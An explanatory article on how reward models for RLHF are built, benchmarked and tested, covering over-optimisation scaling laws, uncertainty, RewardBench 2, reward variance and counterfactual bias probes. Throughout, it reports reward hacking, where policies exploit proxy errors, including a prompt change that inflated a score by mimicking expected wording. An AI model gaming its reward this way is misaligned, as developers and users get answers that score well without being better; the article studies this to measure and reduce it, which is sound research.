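# How reward models are inspected and tested: probing, ensembles and uncertainty estimates

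## What a reward model is and how optimising against it goes wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers build reward models because people cannot grade every answer that a language model produces during training. Instead, people or another AI system compare a limited number of answers. The reward model learns to predict those comparisons and can then score as many further answers as the developer likes. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

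The language model being trained is called the policy. The reference policy is the same model before this training starts, usually already fine-tuned on example answers. At first, the policy's answers improve as its scores rise. Because the reward model's scores only approximate what people want, with further training the scores often keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this later stage over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

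### Turning comparisons into numbers

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. To get from such labels to a score, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under it, the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B on prompt x depends only on the difference between their rewards:

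P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so roughly 73 labellers in 100 should pick A. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, writes the training loss for each pair as −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. For the pair above, the loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. A network that gave every response the same reward would be purely guessing, and its loss would be log 2, about 0.69, on each pair.

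This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that any preference dataset is fitted equally well by a whole family of reward models. A raw score therefore has no fixed zero. A response that scores 1.2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.2 on another, and two reward models can give the same response very different scores while agreeing on every comparison. This matters when taking the minimum or median of several models' scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues add a small centring term to the loss.

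Networks of this kind are one of several ways to score answers. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that a developer prompts to pick the better of two responses. Eisenstein and colleagues prompted Google's PaLM 2 to compare responses in both orders, drew eight verdicts for each order and took the majority. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge marks one at a time. An automatically checked reward comes from a program that runs code against its tests or compares a final answer with a known solution, but much of what people ask of an assistant has no checkable answer. *RewardUQ* still describes learned reward models as central to aligning language models with human preferences.

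Changing the scorer or the method does not obviously remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds over-optimisation in RLHF, in methods that train on preferences directly and in selection among finished answers. It can also happen without changing the policy's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case where a prompt change raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected wording, without improving the system's precision in identifying defects.

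### Two ways to use the scores

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler way to use a reward model. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires n generations for each answer.

Selection of this kind still produces a new distribution of answers. Researchers measure how far it has moved from the reference policy by the KL divergence, in nats. They sample responses from the optimised policy and average the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under that policy than under the reference. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is usually given as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and only about 10 for n = 60,000.

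For years papers gave this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap between the formula and the true divergence is small when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one. That should hold for paragraphs of prose at moderate n and fail for yes-or-no questions, so the older plots are probably fine for long answers.

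Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, nothing would hold the policy near its starting point, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty and maximise

average reward − λ × KL(policy, reference policy)

where λ sets the price of moving away. As Beirami and colleagues note, this objective has an exact solution: each response keeps its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by e^(reward/λ) and rescaled so that the total is 1. With λ = 1, a response whose reward is one point higher than another's gains on it by a factor of 2.7. With λ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and small errors in the reward turn into very large changes in behaviour. The constant C(x) drops out here too, since it multiplies every response to the prompt by the same amount. In practice nobody can compute the exact solution for a language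 model, and developers approach it step by step, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022; conference version 2023) reported the founding measurements of over-optimisation. Tracking true quality throughout a run would take an enormous number of human labels, so the three OpenAI researchers used a model in place of human labellers. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project supplied the gold reward, which they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs to supply the proxy rewards. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy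 against each proxy, both by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold and proxy rewards throughout.

They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward starts at zero by definition, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Two constants, α and β, describe each curve. Broadly, α is the initial rate of gain and β is how strongly the curve is bent down. The peak positions below were found by setting the slope of the fitted formulas to zero.

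| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at distance d | d(α − β d) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at which it peaks | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α² / 4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 × peak distance | about 2.7 × peak distance |

(One figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score itself. By the formula it is the distance at which the maximum falls.)

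With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 150 draws per prompt. The gold reward there is one standard deviation above its starting value.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still held. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, and they say it probably fails for very small distances.

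One of the example prompts from Gao and colleagues is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold reward is also only a network's output, and here it was slightly higher for the pothole than for the sponge. Gao and colleagues warn that results for individual prompts are noisier than the averaged curves.

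Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. As the proxy's parameter count grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of that count, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. A smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it further out. More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no similarly regular relationship for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.686 after one pass, while 8,000 distinct comparisons gave 0.655.

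Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimising against the reward model than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same change in gold reward, both while gold reward was rising and after it began to fall. The same KL divergence therefore does not represent the same amount of optimisation under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

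In their runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better quality at a given distance. They caution that this may depend on their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also found that the penalty had limited value. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and this made the final policy markedly worse. This is to be expected, because the penalty is the same for a given distance whether the policy has really improved or has exploited an error in the reward model.

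### What later work kept and what it changed

Later experiments have reproduced the basic shape of the curve. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models and found the same qualitative pattern. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. They measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted those win rates too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues gave for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The evidence that the curve rises and then falls is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact logarithm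 in the formula.

True reward does not always fall under optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simple counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the responses are still ranked correctly, so best-of-n can use the proxy without harm. The harm depends on whether the errors line up with what optimisation favours. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain conditions and for a class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as n grows. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The abstract calls the familiar rise and fall inevitable, which overstates the theorem, since the theorem also allows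 steady improvement. In practice, the result means there is at most one peak to look for.

The dependence on data, which Gao and colleagues had left without a formula, now has a candidate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, start from an idealised problem: each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the optimiser knows only the results of M comparisons. Those comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of m draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A limit K on the KL divergence caps the gain in the same way. Together,

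gain in gold reward ≤ s √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical advice that follows is to let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, and a looser one invites over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts. The height of the gold peak closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variance, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and they could statistically distinguish the two logarithmic forms only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels.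 Under either form, the peak rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6. The researchers trained no policy and used no human labels, so it is unclear whether the rule holds for a full RLHF run.

New preference labels on the policy's current outputs may reduce over-optimisation more than a larger set of labels on its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting a run into k rounds and training a new reward model on new labels before each would raise the final gold reward by β d log k. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with small open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, most clearly when each new reward model was trained on all the preference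 data collected so far. For most methods the gains tailed off after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. This pattern at least agrees in direction with the calculation, since log k also grows more slowly as k increases.

Nearly all of these numbers come from experiments in which the gold reward is itself a model. Such experiments capture the gap between a proxy and its labels but, as Gao and colleagues say, leave out the further gap between the labels and what people want, so they probably understate the problem.

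### Why the fall is a matter of distribution shift

Some of the shortfall is plain selection. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Whoever picks the highest proxy score picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues work out the split: of every point gained on the proxy, the expected share that is real is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

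With equal variances, a response two points above average on the proxy is on average one point above on the gold reward. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most. But under this formula the average gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does, so this sort of noise explains why the gold reward improves less than the proxy, but not why it starts to fall.

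Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the policy's answers moving away from the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that this is no longer true. Wolf and colleagues describe the same mechanism more generally. The labelled responses came from the policy before optimisation, and the optimised policy writes text unlike anything in that training set, which the reward model still has to score. As the policy gets better at raising the score, its answers move further from the training data and the score becomes less reliable.

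In the idealised model of Aouad and colleagues, the proxy for each response is exactly the expected gold reward given the labels. For a response that appears in no comparison, this is the average. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward, though the gain levels off. A trained network has no such guarantee, because it extrapolates and can give a high score to a response about which its data contain almost no information.

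Eisenstein and colleagues observed that extrapolation directly. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The 25 had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. On a summarisation task, for example, the 3-billion-parameter models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. During reinforcement learning against one of them, the models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's new answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The preference data had constrained the models' behaviour on familiar text, but their behaviour on other text depended largely on the random seed.

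### Two kinds of uncertainty

The disagreement among those 25 models is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from too little relevant training data. For example, if a reward model is trained only on preference pairs with short answers, its score for a 3,000-word essay is close to a guess. Training it on labelled pairs of long essays would make the score more accurate.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the labels themselves. Coste and colleagues say human annotators usually agree 60 to 75% of the time. If two people prefer different poems from the same pair, a thousand more labels will show that opinion is split, but they won't remove the disagreement.

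The Bradley-Terry formula can represent disagreement between labellers, but not uncertainty from a lack of data. A predicted preference of 0.73 means that about 27 in 100 labels would go the other way, but it doesn't show how much data supports that prediction. A prediction of 0.5 is even more ambiguous, because it fits both a pair on which people are known to disagree and a pair of a type absent from the reward model's training data. The difference matters when a policy is optimised against the reward model. Disagreement about two good poems does little damage, but a confident score on unfamiliar text is the sort of error that best-of-n and reinforcement learning select for. Cautious training objectives try to lower the reward mainly on such text.

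## Held-out accuracy and whether it predicts the trained policy

The quickest check on a reward model is its held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs absent from its training data in which it gives the better response the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on its benchmark takes about 8 minutes, whereas finding out how the model affects a policy requires training one. Developers therefore choose reward models largely by accuracy, which makes sense only if accurate reward models also produce good policies. The evidence that they do is fairly strong for best-of-n sampling but weak for reinforcement learning.

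### Building and scoring a benchmark

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark, is a set of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each paired with a chosen and a rejected response. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gives 50%. Many of the prompts came from tests that developers also run on finished language models. Malik and colleagues warn that reward models may already have been trained on this material, and that the shared prompts may partly explain any later agreement between the benchmark and those tests.

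RewardBench 2, which comes mainly from the Allen Institute for AI, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased questions that real users asked chatbots, and the researchers checked them for overlap with twenty common tests. In five of the six categories, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The last column gives the scores of the highest-ranked reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

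| Category | Prompts | What separates right from wrong answers | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Wrong answers contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Only the right answer obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Only the right answer reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The right answer refuses where a rubric calls for it | 96.7 |
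| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers address a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Many answers are right, as with "Name a color of the rainbow" | 81.2 |

The labeling procedure differs by category. For factuality, GPT-4o marked answers as accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of cases where the two disagreed. Some of the wrong answers came from models told to insert subtle errors. Reward models detected these more easily than errors that models made unprompted, so a benchmark with only planted errors would overstate their accuracy. For precise instruction following, small programs checked the constraint, and all four answers came from the same language model so that general writing quality would not reveal the correct one. The researchers checked every math problem by hand.

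A reward model gets a prompt right only if it scores the right answer above all three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues found that scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from having to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A reward model that wins each comparison 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

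The Ties category uses a different rule: every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that strongly favours "red" over "green" when both are right loses points, because a policy trained on it would learn to say "red" every time. The rule doesn't suit a judge that picks one answer out of four, so *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which uses RewardBench 2 to test language-model judges, leaves the category out.

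The final score is the plain average of the six category scores. The top reward model averages 84.1. Two larger models from Contextual AI, which work as judges, follow at 82.1 and 80.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 as a judge and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5, but both models date from the first half of 2025, so their rankings are weak evidence of how current judges would perform.

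The leading model belongs to Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of openly available reward models. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes it as a Bradley-Terry model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) points out that the family's members share a training pipeline but start from different base models, which lets researchers see what the base model contributes. Both papers report that the leading model was still in first place when they were written. The versions built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 78.4, 75.5 and 74.7 on RewardBench 2. The leading model and the Qwen3-8B version both have 8 billion parameters, but their averages are almost 6 points apart, and their scores on precise instruction following are 16 points apart.

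Training data also affects which categories a reward model does well in. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that the Allen Institute had fine-tuned only on example answers. The best one trained on 80,000 preference pairs that Skywork had selected from existing datasets scored 93.7 on focus and 62.9 on factuality. The best one trained on the institute's own 270,000 pairs scored 71.3 on focus and 74.3 on factuality. Two reward models with similar averages can therefore have quite different weaknesses.

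### Style against substance

A reward model can do well on ordinary pairs by rewarding length and formatting, because better answers are often longer and better formatted. RM-Bench is designed to separate these cues from the content. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it as a test of sensitivity to subtle changes in content and robustness to style. RM-Bench takes its prompts from the first RewardBench and varies the style and length of the answers. A reward model would lose points for scoring a long, well-formatted wrong answer above a short correct one.

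Across 17 of their reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, where 1 would mean that the two scores rise together in a straight line. But the researchers had deliberately made three of the 17 bad by training them on flipped labels. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.78. Both benchmarks easily separate broken reward models from sound ones, but their rankings of the sound ones match less closely. Both test only a reward model's final score, whereas another benchmark, MRMBench, tests what simple probes can read from its activations.

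### Best-of-n sampling and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues first tested whether the RewardBench 2 score predicts results in best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven common tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. For each of 113 reward models, the researchers graded the answers it scored highest. The average grade had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

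That is a strong result, but the conditions were favourable. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which raises the correlation. The researchers also tried stronger language models as generators but rejected them, because too many of the 16 answers were already correct and the reward model's choice mattered less. With a strong policy, a difference of a few points on the benchmark may matter little in practice.

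Next, they trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with each of the 17 reward models and averaged the policy's results on nine tests. The untrained policy scored 54.1. Nine of the reward models were sound, came from the same Tulu family as the policy and were trained on the same kind of prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the nine resulting policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Above a fairly low threshold, a higher benchmark score did not noticeably improve the trained policy.

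The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did much worse in PPO, raising the policy's score only to between 54.5 and 56.4, even though they had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 (69.4 to 72.9) and gave the best results in best-of-n. Two reward models from the Tulu family that were trained only on Skywork's preference data fell in between, with policy scores of 57.0 and 58.5.

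The correlations below follow from the scores that Malik and colleagues list for each reward model.

| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three deliberately bad ones | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine sound ones that match the policy | 0.71 | −0.26 |

A single correlation coefficient for PPO would be misleading. Across all 17 reward models the correlation looks respectable, but this depends on the three with flipped labels, which no developer would use. Among the other 14, higher scores went with worse policies, because the highest-scoring reward models were the ones that did not match the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and the first RewardBench.

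They conclude that the reward model should share the policy's lineage. Lineage here includes fine-tuning as well as the pretrained model, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later fine-tuning. The gap persisted with a weaker KL penalty, but the evidence comes from just three mismatched reward models and one starting policy. The researchers did not run the reverse experiment, in which a Llama Instruct policy learns from a Tulu reward model, and they did not establish the cause of the gap. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model.

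### A test with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, judged trained policies by users' preferences. They took nine popular reward models, most near the top of the first RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response that each reward model scored highest became the preferred response, and one from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected response. The researchers trained a copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no further scores during training. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

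The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, though well within the margin of error. The policy trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model, scored lowest at 1172.

Sharing a base model with the policy did not guarantee a better result here. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from an earlier Skywork series, is derived from Llama 3.1 8B, as is the policy, but the policy trained with it scored 1176. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from a different family, scored 1204. DPO may be less sensitive to the match than PPO, because the reward model scores only responses from the original policy.

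Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that take little compute and would have predicted the ranking. They compared 12 metrics in 12 domains, using 16,038 earlier human votes from Chatbot Arena and a second dataset of answers whose correctness can be checked. Plain accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the final outcome, while the correlation for the first RewardBench was negative. Accuracy in a reward model's lowest-scoring categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, reaching a correlation of 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain in which the reward model is weak.

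These figures are very uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and that interval does not account for the many combinations of metric and domain that the researchers compared. The benchmark's human votes and the final votes also came from the same website, so both reflect the tastes of that site's users. The negative result for RewardBench is uncertain too, because the researchers had picked reward models that did well on it, and correlations are unstable when scores fall in a narrow range.

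### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Accuracy and best-of-n both depend only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is the best possible one for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this point. Its central quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses drawn from the policy for one prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

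The simplest kind of policy stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response and converts these numbers into probabilities. During training without a KL penalty, the logit of response y changes at the rate

p(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where p(y) is the current probability of y and the average is over the policy's own responses. If the responses all have nearly the same reward, every bracket is close to zero and the policy hardly moves.

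Suppose a policy gives one of three responses, each a third of the time, and almost never produces gibberish. Two invented reward models score these responses as follows.

| Response | Probability | Wide reward model | Narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fair | 1/3 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Poor | 1/3 | −0.90 | 0.86 |
| Gibberish | almost 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Both reward models rank all four responses correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%, and best-of-n would pick the same response with either. Their scores also span the same range, from −1.00 to 0.90. But nearly all of the narrow model's range lies between gibberish and the other three responses. Its reward variance for this policy is 0.00027, compared with 0.54 for the wide model. The logit of the good response initially rises at a rate of 0.30 with the wide model and 0.0067 with the narrow one. On those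 three responses, the narrow scores are the wide scores divided by 45, plus a constant, so training takes 45 times as long at the same step size.

With a KL penalty, training longer doesn't help. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy for the wide reward model gives the good response more than 99.9% of the time. The best policy for the narrow one gives it only about 40% of the time, because the penalty outweighs that model's small differences in reward.

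Razin and colleagues prove the general version for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward, whether proxy or gold, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can raise the gold reward faster than a perfectly accurate one, though only for the simple kind of policy in the example and with exact gradients. No single reward model is best for every policy, because the variance depends on what the policy is likely to write.

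Developers can rescale the rewards, but a single rescaling of the whole reward model would not help in the toy example, since the two scales already match. Rescaling separately for each prompt would remove the difference entirely, though with a real reward model it would also magnify any noise in the tiny differences between rewards. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, rescales this way in its original form by dividing by the standard deviation of the sampled rewards. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions hold in practice for GRPO too, but the slow-down from a uniformly narrow spread of rewards should be much smaller there.

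In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of six reward models, using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. Five of the six were trained on different mixtures of preference pairs from the policy's own responses and from a public dataset of other language models' responses. The sixth was the gold reward with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

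The negative figures are largely due to the sixth reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the reward models in the same order, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The difference between the two kinds of accuracy is more useful in practice. The reward model trained only on the public pairs was the most accurate of the five on that dataset, at 76.2%, so a benchmark made of other models' text would have ranked it first, but it was the least accurate on the policy's own responses, at 58.7%.

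High variance alone does not make a good reward model. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not in gold reward, because it was inaccurate. With longer training, proxies that had beaten training directly on the gold reward in the first passes levelled off sooner, and the gold reward could then fall.

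### Distances between reward functions

Another approach is to compare two reward functions directly, without labelled pairs. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, and STARC, from Skalse and colleagues, first remove differences that cannot change which policy is best and then measure what remains. When the policy gives a single response to each prompt, those differences are the constant C(x) for each prompt and, if there is no KL penalty, the overall scale of the rewards. Two reward models that differ only in these ways have a distance of zero.

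*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that such distances, unlike accuracy, guarantee a bound on how much true reward is lost by optimising the wrong function. But they require the true reward function, which nobody has in RLHF. They also discard the information that reward variance captures. On the three responses that the policy in the example produces, the distance between the wide and narrow reward models is zero, although training the policy takes 45 times as long with one as with the other.

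### Counting only the errors that do harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem by looking at how different reward model errors affect the trained policy. Training generally lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below the policy's current average, so a reward model that swaps the order of two such responses usually does no damage. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never produces also has little effect.

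Some reward errors even help training. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre but more common one had 0.8, and all the others had −1. When trained on these correct rewards, the policy first moved toward the mediocre response and stalled there. When the researchers changed the mediocre response's reward to an incorrect −1, the policy moved directly to the best response.

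From this they derive a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a ranking error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average reward. Suppose that average is 0.5, the right answer scores 0.2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.3. This ranking is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy.

Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 reward models that covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and three training runs for each combination. ArmoRM again supplied the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. The team saw similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when a GPT model judged the policies. This is the broadest of these reinforcement learning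 tests, and its weak correlations give little reason to trust a small lead on a leaderboard.

Frick and colleagues tested more directly when over-optimisation sets in, which is also a different question from how much a policy improves in a run of fixed length. They had each reward model choose from up to 32 answers that could be checked for correctness, and plotted the share of correct choices against the number of answers. On a set of programming problems, the curves of many reward models turned downwards as the number of answers grew. Averaged over all the sets of problems, the peak and final heights of these curves correlated with the human votes on the DPO policies, though less closely than plain accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the curves may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation.

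Razin and colleagues also found that reward models with high accuracy on the public dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking. A developer can check for this gap before training, but only by collecting new labels on the policy's responses, because no fixed benchmark contains those responses.

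## Finding biases by changing one feature of a response

Accuracy figures do not show which features of a response raise its reward. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers shows only whether length correlates with reward. A reward model that ignored length could still score longer answers higher, because they are often also better formatted, more complete and freer of typing errors. The averages also mix scores from different prompts, which may not be comparable because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves each prompt's constant C(x) undetermined.

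A controlled comparison avoids both problems. A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of a response to one prompt that differ, as far as possible, in one feature only. C(x) cancels within each pair. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a feature as an average over such pairs:

effect = average of [r(x, version with the feature) − r(x, version without it)]

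Statisticians call this an average treatment effect, and its size depends on which responses the average covers. Reber and colleagues found that making unhelpful answers helpful sometimes changes the score by a substantially different amount than making helpful answers unhelpful.

### Rewriting twice

Writing thousands of pairs by hand would be slow, so researchers instruct a language model to change one feature of a response, such as its length, and nothing else. The model usually changes that feature, but it often changes other things too. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever the instruction, so the difference in score between the original and the rewrite also includes a reward for better spelling.

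Their remedy is to have GPT-4o lengthen a short answer and then shorten the result. Both rewrites have the corrected spelling, so comparing them with each other excludes the effect of that correction.

One example from Reber and colleagues is a short answer about first-person shooter games, typed without capital letters. The reward model ArmoRM gave the original 0.117, the lengthened version 0.155 and the re-shortened version 0.147. Comparing the original with the lengthened version gives a length effect of 0.038, but comparing the two rewritten versions gives only 0.007. Across the eight randomly chosen examples they print for length, the average effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight examples are weak evidence, but on the full datasets, comparing average scores also gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did. They suggest that the well-known length bias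 of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

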